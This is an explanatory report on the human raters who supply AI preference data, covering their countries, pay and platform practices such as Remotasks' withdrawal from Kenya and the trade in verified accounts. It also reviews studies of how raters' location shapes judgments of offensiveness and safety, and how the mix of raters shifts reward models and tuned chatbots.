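| Philippines: Remotasks | Images and video, some text editing for language models | Not stated |
| Kenya: Sama | Object labelling, sorting of violent and sexual material | No sign of it |
| Kenya: Remotasks, until March 2024 | Copywriting, media labelling, "AI model training" | Possibly |
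| India: Outlier | Comparing answers from two models | Yes |

The last row comes from one of more than 50 interviews that the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch conducted for its investigation *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Nearly all the interviewees worked on language models, including some in Britain, Portugal, Germany and the United States.

### The Remotasks withdrawal

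The trouble in Kenya began in December 2023, when the wallet service AirTM told Remotasks workers that it was investigating money they had earned on the platform, and they could no longer withdraw it. Okinyi reports that AirTM later froze their accounts, saying that people had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks.

Remotasks told its Kenyan workers by email that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from 8 March 2024. It promised to pay them for completed work. Wanga (2024) notes in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* that the company did not give specific reasons. It also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month and stopped accepting new ones in India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland, according to Gold's summary of an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Many workers found out only when they tried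 to log in.

The company has given different explanations for the closures. A spokesperson told Rest of World that they were for "enhanced security protocols" and blamed an administrative error for the poor communication. In late 2025 the company acknowledged to Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said that it had closed workers' accounts because they had broken its rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks.

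The workers say the company hadn't paid them. Chris, one of the people Okinyi interviewed, couldn't pay his rent and had to move in with a friend. Ephantus Kanyugi, a leader of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told CBS News that Remotasks would close an account just before payday and claim that the worker had violated a policy. The association has considered legal action. The two sides may partly disagree about which work the company owed money for. The company told CBS News that it had paid for work done "in line with our community guidelines", which would leave it free to withhold money from anyone it accused of breaking them.

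Breaches by individual workers are not a convincing reason for ending operations in a whole country. Public complaints are another possible motive, and CBS News reports that Remotasks left as Kenyan workers began to speak out. But those complaints wouldn't explain why the company also left Pakistan or turned away new workers in Poland. A worry about fraud would fit all seven countries better, and AirTM's investigation had begun three months before the closure. However, "security" is vague and could also cover a client's request.

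Scale's withdrawal, whatever the reasons, probably explains why the company's part of NVIDIA's data, published a year later, includes no raters in Kenya or Nigeria. OpenTrain AI can pay people in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, so neither sanctions nor a lack of payment routes forced Scale out. India supplied a fifth of NVIDIA's coding raters despite the block on new Remotasks accounts. Existing members could presumably keep working, or Scale may have recruited Indians through Outlier instead.

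Kenyan workers have since found other clients. Dosunmu and Waithira (2025), in *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models*, a Rest of World article, describe a man named Ken working in Nairobi at three in the morning, when it was eight in Beijing. He was repeatedly watching clips of waves and a yoga pose to decide whether they were in slow motion. China's AI developers can evidently draw on workers whom an American vendor has dropped. But Ken was classifying video, so his answers wouldn't teach a chatbot what Kenyans consider a good reply.

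### Pay by country

Vendors often pay different rates for the same work depending on where the worker lives. Appen's chief technology officer told MIT Technology Review that it adjusts the price of each task to the local minimum wage. Mindrift, a Toloka platform, bases its rates on expertise, language and regional cost-of-living indexes, according to Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025). Scale AI says its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates.

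Adjusting pay for local living costs can give workers in different countries similar living standards, but it also gives the vendor a reason to send work wherever those costs are lowest. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that Kenya's data labellers often earn a few dollars a day.

| Worker or role | Pay per hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Sama | $1.50–2 | Gross pay, as workers reported it |
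| India, Outlier | about $1.30–2 | $20–30 credited for roughly 15 hours of comparing answers, never paid out |
| Portugal, Outlier | about $4 | One worker's estimate, including unpaid time |
| Germany, Outlier | $7 | One worker's estimate, including unpaid time |
| United States, Outlier | under $5 | One worker's estimate, including unpaid time |
| United Kingdom, Outlier, from December 2024 | $15 | Starting rate for evaluating answers |
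| Outlier specialists, late 2025 | $30–50 | Advertised rate |
| All AI-training roles on AITraining.jobs, December 2026 | $50 | Median advertised rate |

None of these figures compares two countries for the same task on the same date, and several come from a single person, but they show how much earnings can differ from advertised rates. Over three months, John, a literature student in Brighton, did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training for Outlier. Even at the full $15 for every paid hour, he would have averaged $11.25 an hour once training is counted, below the British minimum wage.

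The Indian worker's case is the most relevant to preference data because the job was to compare answers from two AI models. Outlier suspended the worker's account for an alleged policy breach before paying anything, and it did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about the wage theft accusations. If people in low-wage countries find they can't rely on being paid, those with other options will probably leave, and the platform will lose their judgments.

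A client can also set a minimum wage. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour, eight times the highest wage Sama's workers reported. If Anthropic applies that rule everywhere, a vendor saves much less by hiring in Kenya instead of the United States, and may decide that the savings aren't worth the extra trouble. A rule meant to protect workers in poor countries could therefore lead vendors to hire fewer of them. Rojas doesn't report whether the minimum applies worldwide or where Anthropic's suppliers recruit.

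### The move to experts

Since 2024, vendors have focused more on hiring people with degrees or professional experience to judge harder answers. Rojas found Outlier advertising for biologists, Malay speakers and people who could discuss code in Spanish. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, investment bankers and journalists who train models through platforms such as Mercor and Surge AI, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour.

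Pay rates vary widely by platform. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs found that the median advertised rate for medical and nursing roles was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. For software roles, rates ranged from $30 at Rise Data Labs to $110 at IXO. The median for mathematics and science roles open to people in the United States was $90.

Much of this work seems to be going to rich countries. Rojas reports that the industry is expanding in America and Europe, and by Deel's count, more than half of all AI trainers were in the United States in 2025. Some expertise is also specific to one country. A client that wants someone to check advice on American tax law will look for an American accountant, even if an equally able one in Lagos would cost a fraction as much.

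Mindrift's advertisements suggest a wider search. It posted more than 5,770 in 62 countries between mid-March and mid-July 2025. Only 10 per cent were for the United States, and South Africa came third. But the advertisements had only 238 different titles, because Mindrift listed the same roles repeatedly. It also doesn't promise work to people who join. Tasneem, a South African member, told Pulitzer Center that there was "definitely not enough work for 10,000 people", the number Mindrift had just celebrated reaching.

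A vendor can benefit from recruiting people it doesn't yet need. Mindrift tells clients on its website that if they ask for 50 cybersecurity experts, it will already have found and vetted them. Experts interviewed for the investigation use the term labour hedging for this practice of signing up a large pool of workers to show clients and investors that a company can grow. The countries named in a vendor's recruitment advertisements are therefore a poor guide to where its raters live.

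Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who has studied data work for more than a decade, doubts that the workforce has changed as much as the advertising has. He has long met people with master's degrees and doctorates who were training simple image-recognition systems, and he says that most data workers still live in poorer countries. Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association, says that annotators with doctorates get paid like everyone else. But both are talking about data work of all kinds, most of which could remain in poorer countries even if the people who judge the most difficult answers increasingly live in rich ones.

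Workers in rich countries aren't necessarily more secure. GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in the United States in September 2025, after several complained about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said the subcontractor was responsible for its own employees.

### Accounts with the wrong country

When pay depends on location, an account in a rich country is valuable to someone in a poor one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents how people use Facebook and WhatsApp to trade verified crowdwork accounts. Some buy an account outright, while others do the work on an owner's behalf and share the money. Buyers and sellers mentioned Outlier most often, but accounts for Prolific and CrowdGen were also for sale.

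The reporters posed as the Romanian owner of an account and offered to let someone else work on it for 40 per cent of the earnings. The six people who replied and wanted the work were all from Kenya. One of them, Victor, said he trained language models and showed the reporters a Canadian account he had used the week before. Its owner let him keep half the pay. Jonathan, in Nairobi, had used an Italian account for mathematics tasks until the project ended.

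AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many of the applicants were Kenyan because Remotasks had once been a large employer in Kenya. If so, some Kenyans kept working on Scale's tasks through Outlier after Scale withdrew from the country, and Scale's records would have listed them as Canadians or Italians.

Nobody knows how common this is. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and one took $100 from the reporters and never handed over an account, so an advertisement doesn't prove that a working account exists. Outlier says that every worker must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It does catch some, since another Kenyan complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts.

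The trade probably distorts the records mainly in one direction. Kenyans want Canadian accounts because they pay more, but few people want Indian accounts, one of which a seller offered to the reporters for $25. A vendor's breakdown by country will therefore tend to overstate how many raters live in rich countries. If one in ten of the Canadian accounts in the general section of NVIDIA's data had a worker somewhere else, about 1 per cent of that section's raters would be recorded in the wrong country. That would hardly change the overall breakdown, but a section with no recorded Kenyans could have included several.

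False locations matter more to anyone who compares countries. If some of the "Canadians" in a study are really Kenyans, Canadian and Kenyan preferences will look more alike than they are. Academic researchers may have this problem too, because many recruit through Prolific, and AlgorithmWatch also found Prolific accounts for sale.

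## Do people in different countries judge model answers differently?

Most studies that compare raters in different countries find that their judgments differ, at least about what is offensive or unsafe. These differences are much smaller than those between people in the same country, but they can still affect a model. Training combines the judgments of many people, and in a big enough group, individual quirks largely cancel out while the tastes that a country's raters share remain.

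### Offensive comments in 21 countries

One of the most careful comparisons used social media comments instead of chatbot answers. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, including Egypt, Ghana, India, Brazil, China and the United States. All of them said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment.

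*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same data, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, but not between North America and Western Europe. Raters in Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19, while raters in Oceania and in a region combining China with some other Asian countries gave the lowest, 0.80. That gap is less than a third of the standard deviation of the scores within either group.

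The regional differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status, although they tested these one at a time. They also gave half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the differences a little but didn't remove them.

The results for China are less certain. Raters there found far fewer comments offensive than raters anywhere else, but more than two-thirds of these raters were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

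### Countries and individuals

Davani and colleagues also estimated where the variation in scores came from. Differences between individuals explained 39.5 per cent of it, differences between countries 2.9 per cent and differences between regions 0.7 per cent. The rest came from differences between the comments or was left unexplained by the statistical model. Geography therefore accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation between raters.

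Part of the individual variation came from moral values. People who cared more than others in their country about protecting people from harm tended to find the comments more offensive. A country's average level of this concern had no significant effect.

A person's country is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a comment, but it is a better predictor of a large group's average rating. By these figures, if a company averages the scores of 11 people from one country, the effect of individual differences shrinks to about the size of the national differences. With 1,000 people, it almost vanishes, while the national differences remain. Hiring more raters in the same country makes the average more precise but no more representative of other countries.

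These figures mainly measure how strict people are overall. If Egyptians find every comment slightly more offensive than Australians do, the two groups will disagree about which comments a filter should block, but they might still agree about which of two answers is worse. Location changes preference data only if people in different countries rank answers differently.

In one example from D3CODE, a comment blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes in sport. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries called it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions did not. This split does not simply divide the West from everywhere else, though each comment had so few raters per region that any single example could be due to chance.

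### Chatbot safety in India and the United States

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States to judge the safety of chatbot replies in 990 conversations. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something undesirable. Between 60 and 70 raters assessed each conversation for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems.

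Their paper focuses on a second set of 350 conversations, which only Americans rated. Even within one country, the verdict depended on who was judging. The raters' majority verdict differed from a trust and safety expert's on 34 per cent of the conversations, usually because the expert thought a conversation unsafe and the raters didn't.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets, including DICES and D3CODE. They grouped raters' countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict safety ratings even after they accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

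The table shows the share of the remaining difference between raters that the zones explained. It leaves out a dataset in which 97 per cent of raters came from one zone, and another in which people from each culture judged a different set of images.

| What people judged | Where the raters were from | Raters | Difference between raters explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES) | US, India | 119 | 6.5% |
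| Offensiveness of comments (D3CODE) | 21 countries | about 4,300 | 4.8% |
| Severity of harmful topics | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Turkey, US, Vietnam | about 1,400 | 3.2% |
| Toxicity of posts | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, UK, US | about 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Participants' own chatbot conversations (PRISM) | More than 10 countries | about 1,300 | 1.1% |
| Safety of AI-generated images | UK and US residents born in more than 10 countries | 636 | None |

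The last row suggests that place of birth may add little among people who now live in the same two countries, at least once their ethnicity is known.

Even if country explains only a few per cent of the difference between raters, it can change many verdicts. Saakyan and colleagues found 130 conversations among the 990 in DICES (13.1 per cent) that a majority in exactly one cultural group would probably call unsafe. In 107 of these the group was almost certainly the Indian raters, and in the other 23 it was the Americans. A company that used only American raters would probably have passed those 107 conversations as safe.

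That estimate counted an item as probably splitting the groups if the chance of a split was above 50 per cent. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent cut the share of qualifying items across the datasets from roughly 10 per cent to 3 per cent. Small groups can also split by chance. Under the study's formula, an item qualifies if all three raters in one group call it unsafe and only one of three in the other group does. Chance splits are less of a concern for DICES, where dozens of people rated each conversation.

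Platform effects are harder to rule out. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) found that safety judgments differed significantly by both region and annotation platform. As with NVIDIA's two vendors, some apparent differences between countries may therefore be differences between platforms.

### Choosing between chatbot answers

PRISM, the academic dataset by Kirk and colleagues, is closer to how labs collect preferences. Participants wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four of 21 language models, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects, and gave no guidelines on what made a good answer.

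Most of the opening prompts fell into 22 topics. Some topics were significantly more common among people with particular characteristics, such as being born in a certain region. But every topic came up among people from a wide range of backgrounds, and the type of conversation participants were asked to have also significantly affected what they discussed.

This freedom makes it hard to interpret which models people in each region preferred. No two participants rated the same conversation. If Latin Americans ask more about one subject and Europeans about another, a model could be popular in Latin America because it is good at the first subject, even if everyone has the same taste in answers. The 1.1 per cent for PRISM in the table could also partly reflect what people chose to ask.

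In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using the same prompts in each country. They ran the survey before collecting their preference dataset, Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and participants read everything in a local language.

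Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to express different values. For most prompts, one answer was traditional and religious and another secular, or one emphasized security and another personal freedom, and the third struck a balance between them. The fourth was the standard answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

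People's values differed widely within each of the five countries. Every country had a substantial share of people with each of the four combinations of values, such as traditional and security-minded, or secular and freedom-minded. A company could therefore find raters with very different values within the United States if it recruited broadly.

The survey may exaggerate this variety because each participant saw only about seven prompts for each pair of values. With so few prompts, about a quarter of people who picked at random among the three prepared answers would appear to have distinct values, scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is balanced.

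Ordinary preference data may hide real differences between countries. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. A devout rater in Brazil and an atheist in France may seem to agree because they haven't seen any answers they would rate differently.

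### Similar groups and unstable answers

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of agreement across groups. The researchers asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each. They recorded how often people chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled option. English and American raters both chose the assertive option 49 per cent of the time and the empathetic one 42 per cent of the time. The largest gap between them was four percentage points, on emotional control.

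This is good evidence that English and American raters are alike, and it fits D3CODE's finding of no significant difference between North America and Western Europe. Replacing American raters with British ones might therefore change little. The study can't show much about the rest of the world, because it grouped all other raters as "Other", and they supplied only 7 per cent of the ratings. Averages can also hide disagreement, since two groups could be equally assertive overall but in different situations.

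Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded preferences aren't stable preferences, because people will answer a question even when they have no settled view. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness, one person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 and a reworded version as 0.

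The researchers' best-known figure comes from PluriHarms. They measured how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, compared with that person's scores for random groups of prompts. They then simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. Leaving out the less consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. This figure is easy to misread as the share of preferences that are not genuine.

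The figure is based on few prompts. According to the appendix, only 17 had a different verdict when the panels used only the more consistent raters. The measure may also penalise careful raters, because someone who gives a mild question about self-harm a 10 and a dangerous one a 90 will look less consistent than someone who gives both a 90. But the repeated scores for "Hello" don't have this weakness, and they show that at least some ratings contain little information about what a person wants.

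Inconsistent answers could hide real differences between countries or create false ones. Random clicking looks much the same everywhere, so it tends to make countries seem more alike. However, the less consistent PluriHarms raters scored prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. If raters in one country were more rushed and therefore less consistent, that country might appear more tolerant than it is. Age, education and political views barely predicted who was inconsistent, but the PluriHarms analysis did not include country.

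### Which tasks should be most sensitive?

Location should matter least for arithmetic and code, though none of these studies tested such tasks across countries. PRISM's participants largely agreed that being factual, fluent and helpful was important for a model, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about the importance of its values, with widely scattered scores that averaged 54.

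Judgments of style and politeness probably depend more on where raters live, but there is little direct evidence. In one of Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas, an office worker learns that a colleague is spreading lies about them, in a workplace where people dislike conflict. Eighty per cent of raters advised confronting the colleague immediately. The study had too few people outside England and the United States to tell whether raters in Tokyo or Jakarta would give the same advice.

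The evidence is strongest for judgments of offence and safety, where several datasets point to modest differences between countries. These differences are probably largest when the content involves religion or politics. In D3CODE, raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. They disagreed less about comments chosen for their moral language, so people in different countries don't necessarily disagree just because a subject is moral.

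Saakyan and colleagues give the example of an angry comment telling the Catholic Church to "wise up". None of the eight raters from more secular countries found it offensive, but all five from a group of more traditional countries did. A model trained on only one group's ratings would learn to talk about the Church very differently from a model trained on the other's, though thirteen people are too few to establish how whole cultures feel about it.

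### Raters and their compatriots

A reliable difference between two countries' raters may not reflect how their populations differ. D3CODE, like many rating projects, included only people who were fluent in English. In Brazil or China, such people are probably better educated than average and more familiar with American media. If this brings their tastes closer to American ones, the study understates how much the countries differ.

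Language, rather than values, could also explain some differences in ratings. Davani and colleagues let participants say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6 per cent of comments, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that included China. People in Australia are unlikely to understand English comments less well than people in China, so some raters may have guessed instead of admitting that a comment had confused them. If they missed an insult, their ratings would make them seem more tolerant of it than they were.

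Platforms also attract some groups more than others. Davani and colleagues reserved at least 15 per cent of places in each region for people aged 50 or over, because this age group uses crowdwork platforms less. PRISM's participants, who came from Prolific, were disproportionately white, Western and educated. In late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch, 84 per cent of them had used a language model, either directly or inside another product. People used to chatbots may have come to like chatbot prose, or grown tired of it.

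Researchers can reduce these problems by recruiting a national sample and working in local languages, as the Community Alignment survey did. Saakyan and colleagues recommend using a rater's country of birth or longest residence, instead of current residence, to represent their culture. They trust nationality less, partly because people with more than one nationality may report whichever pays best.

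Labs that hire through English-language platforms get a narrower group. A lab that added 200 fluent English speakers in Lagos to an American pool would learn something about Nigerian preferences, but it might learn much less about the preferences of a Hausa speaker in Kano who has never done online work.

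## Does the raters' location show up in the trained model?

Raters' location can in principle affect the trained model, because a reward model combines everyone's choices into one score, and a change in the mix of raters can reverse which of two answers scores higher. It is much less clear how far this has happened in models people use. Researchers have tuned models separately on ratings from men and women, and from liberals and conservatives, but apparently no one has published the same test for countries with everything else held constant. Most of the other evidence is indirect, and some effects that people attribute to raters may have other causes.

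### How two groups become one score

Labs commonly train reward models with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the version used for language models. The probability *P* that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y depends only on *d*, the reward for X minus the reward for Y:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

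If the two rewards are equal, *P* is 50 per cent. If X's reward is higher by 1, *P* is 73 per cent.

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Suppose many raters compare X with Y, and a share *p* of them choose X. The penalty for a poor fit is then:

loss = −*p* ln *P* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *P*)

The slope of this loss with respect to *d* is *P* − *p*, so the loss is lowest when *P* equals *p*. Solving for the reward gap gives:

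*d* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

This is the log-odds of the pooled preference rate, so it depends only on the overall share of raters who chose X, not on which raters they were.

Now suppose that 40 per cent of group A prefer X, compared with 70 per cent of group B. If each group supplies half the comparisons, 55 per cent of the choices favour X and the reward gap is about +0.20. If group A supplies 90 per cent, only 43 per cent favour X and the gap is about −0.28. The gap becomes negative once group A supplies more than two-thirds of the comparisons, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

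The effect on the language model can be larger. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard theory, in which tuning multiplies the odds that the model gives X instead of Y by e to the power of β*d*. A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the model's behavior before tuning. The last column of the table is for a model that gave X and Y equally often before tuning, with β set to 10.

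| Comparisons from group A | Pooled preference for X | Reward gap | How often the tuned model gives X instead of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 | over 99% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 66.7% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | −0.28 | 6% |
| 100% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

With β at 1, the tuned model would give X 55 per cent of the time in the second row, matching the raters' preference. With β at 10, a narrow majority among the raters becomes a large majority in the model's answers. A change in who rates that shifts the pooled preference by 12 points then shifts how often the model gives X by 82 points.

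The flip happens only if most of one group prefers X and most of the other does not. If 60 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other prefer X, then X gets the higher reward with any mix of raters, and location affects only the size of the reward gap. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives X only once in a thousand times, a reward gap of +0.20 raises that to about seven in a thousand, even at β = 10.

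Real training is also more complicated than this example. A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it generalises from other comparisons, and labs may discard ratings that disagree with the rest. The groups may also judge different prompts. If French raters judge only French answers, a reward model can learn their preferences separately, because the prompt's language distinguishes them from everyone else's. The mix of countries should therefore matter most when raters from many countries judge the same kind of prompt in the same language, usually English.

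### Choosing a model and training one

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM data to simulate small panels choosing one of 21 existing models for everybody, with separate simulations for their British and American samples. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random, while others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over. Each panel chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers then checked how much the rest of the sample liked that model.

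Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the American sample, all-male panels also made worse choices for the sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels did at least as well as mixed ones by that measure, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which an average satisfaction score would not have shown.

American participants chose even the most popular model's answer at most 45 per cent of the time when they saw it alongside three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

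The simulation varied sex, ethnicity and age within a country, so it provides little direct evidence about location. The full PRISM sample includes some regional comparisons. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, Meta's Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But when Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could come first, so some of these differences are probably noise. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

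Choosing among finished models is also different from training one. The closest recent training experiment is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and had each person rate five chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. They then tuned seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

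The resulting models behaved differently. Those tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046 on the same measure. These effects were small but statistically significant, and consistent across the seven models.

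Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores. If its scoring reflects white liberals' view of emotional awareness more closely than other people's, models tuned on those other people's ratings would score lower even if the raters themselves found them sensitive. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with the scores 85 per cent of the time, but two experts can't establish how each group would have judged the models.

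Ali and colleagues tested whether raters' country, Germany or the United States, helped to predict their ratings, and found no significant effect on any of the five qualities they measured. This fits the earlier evidence that raters in North America and Western Europe judge offensiveness similarly. The study did not train a separate model on each country's ratings, but two such models would probably have turned out much the same. The result doesn't rule out a difference between, say, American and Egyptian raters.

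How the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect than who supplied them. Tuning on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 using the majority verdict and 0.039 using only unanimous ratings. The last figure is partly due to having less data. Still, a lab that recruits widely and then discards disagreement could lose much of what the new raters added.

### Dialects, languages and opinions

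*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares models before and after companies and researchers turned them into chatbots. It covers four chatbots built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, models from 2023. Most were first trained on example answers and then tuned on preferences, and the team could examine these two stages separately.

The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word for another to guess. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. The models read each conversation up to the correct guess and had to supply the word. Before tuning, they guessed about 5 to 8 per cent of the words correctly, with little difference between dialects. Training on example answers improved their accuracy in all three dialects, but most in American English.

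| Training on example answers | Gain in Indian English | Gain in Nigerian English | Gain in American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | 15.2 points | 20.3 points | 29.3 points |
| Mistral to OpenChat | 20.3 points | 27.9 points | 36.3 points |

The gap between dialects grew from about one percentage point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning contributed much less. It significantly improved the American score for the chatbot Zephyr, but the changes for the chatbot Starling were not significant.

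The results for languages were more encouraging, partly by accident. Tülu's developers meant to train the chatbot on English examples, but 13.1 per cent turned out to be in other languages. Its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's examples were 99.9 per cent English, and its scores on a separate question-answering test fell in six of the nine languages. Here too, the example answers seem to explain the results better than the raters do.

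Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerians' more than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points, but after tuning they agreed with Americans' more, by 3.5 points. They already agreed with Americans' more than with Jordanians' or Chinese respondents', and after tuning those gaps had grown from 0.3 to 4.5 points and from 1.4 to 3.1 points. For all four chatbots, agreement with Americans rose relative to agreement with people in these three countries, but not significantly relative to Germans or Australians.

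American raters may not have caused this, because only Llama 2 Chat learned directly from human preferences. GPT-4 did the rating for the other three chatbots. Human raters had helped to train GPT-4, so their preferences may have reached these chatbots indirectly, but OpenAI has not published where those people lived. Meta did not release the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so outsiders can't separate the effect of its raters from that of its example answers.

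### A reward model's favourite countries

In their best-known result, Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Starling on the question "Where are you from?" It scored answers naming English-speaking Western countries higher than those naming countries in the Middle East or Africa. They then collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and tried 181 countries as answers to each.

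On average, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4 per cent of the other countries, and only Morocco ranked higher. Western Sahara, North Korea, Turkmenistan and the Central African Republic ranked lowest. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, the model's ranking correlated closely with Americans' opinions of them (0.93, where 1 is a perfect match).

The correlation doesn't show that Americans' ratings produced the ranking. The feedback came from GPT-4, and people in Britain or Canada might rank many of the same countries similarly. More importantly, the bias did not seem to reach the chatbot. Starling's own ranking of countries had little in common with its reward model's, but closely resembled those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning included few questions of this kind, so the chatbot's answers still reflected its earlier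 training. A biased reward model may therefore have little effect on subjects that rarely come up during tuning.

### Newer models and what they learn from examples

Bhatia and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 support the view that example answers matter more than preference tuning. At many points during training, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

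Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of the change happened in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples. Preference tuning usually changed these positions less, though one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points.

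Bhatia and colleagues found a reason for the weaker effect. In ordinary preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers tend to express nearly the same values, so a model can learn little about values from the choice between them. Preference tuning changed the model's positions more when the researchers made artificial pairs of answers that clearly disagreed. They didn't test human raters in different countries, but their results suggest that the answers raters are given to compare can limit how much a model learns from any group of raters.

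Zhang and colleagues found the same limit when they used PRISM's prompts and answers. If someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, for example, raters who would prefer an answer about faith can't show it unless they see one. None of the four tuning methods Zhang and colleagues tried could reliably teach a model traditional values from PRISM's answers, even though the answers came from 21 models.

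The models could write traditional answers when asked. When Zhang and colleagues told one model to produce four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and all the tuning methods then worked better. Hiring raters in Cairo may therefore teach a lab little if the responses they compare all reflect Californian values.

Raters can also influence a model by writing its examples, as the InstructGPT contractors did. If examples set a model's values as strongly as these experiments suggest, the location of the people who write them may matter more than that of the people who compare answers. None of the experiments compared examples written in different countries, though.

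### Young men in sub-Saharan Africa

A more recent study, *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that models are especially unlike one group of people. The researchers had four small Llama and Qwen models label social media posts and comments for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or unacceptability. They then picked out the cases in which a model chose a label that no human annotator had given.

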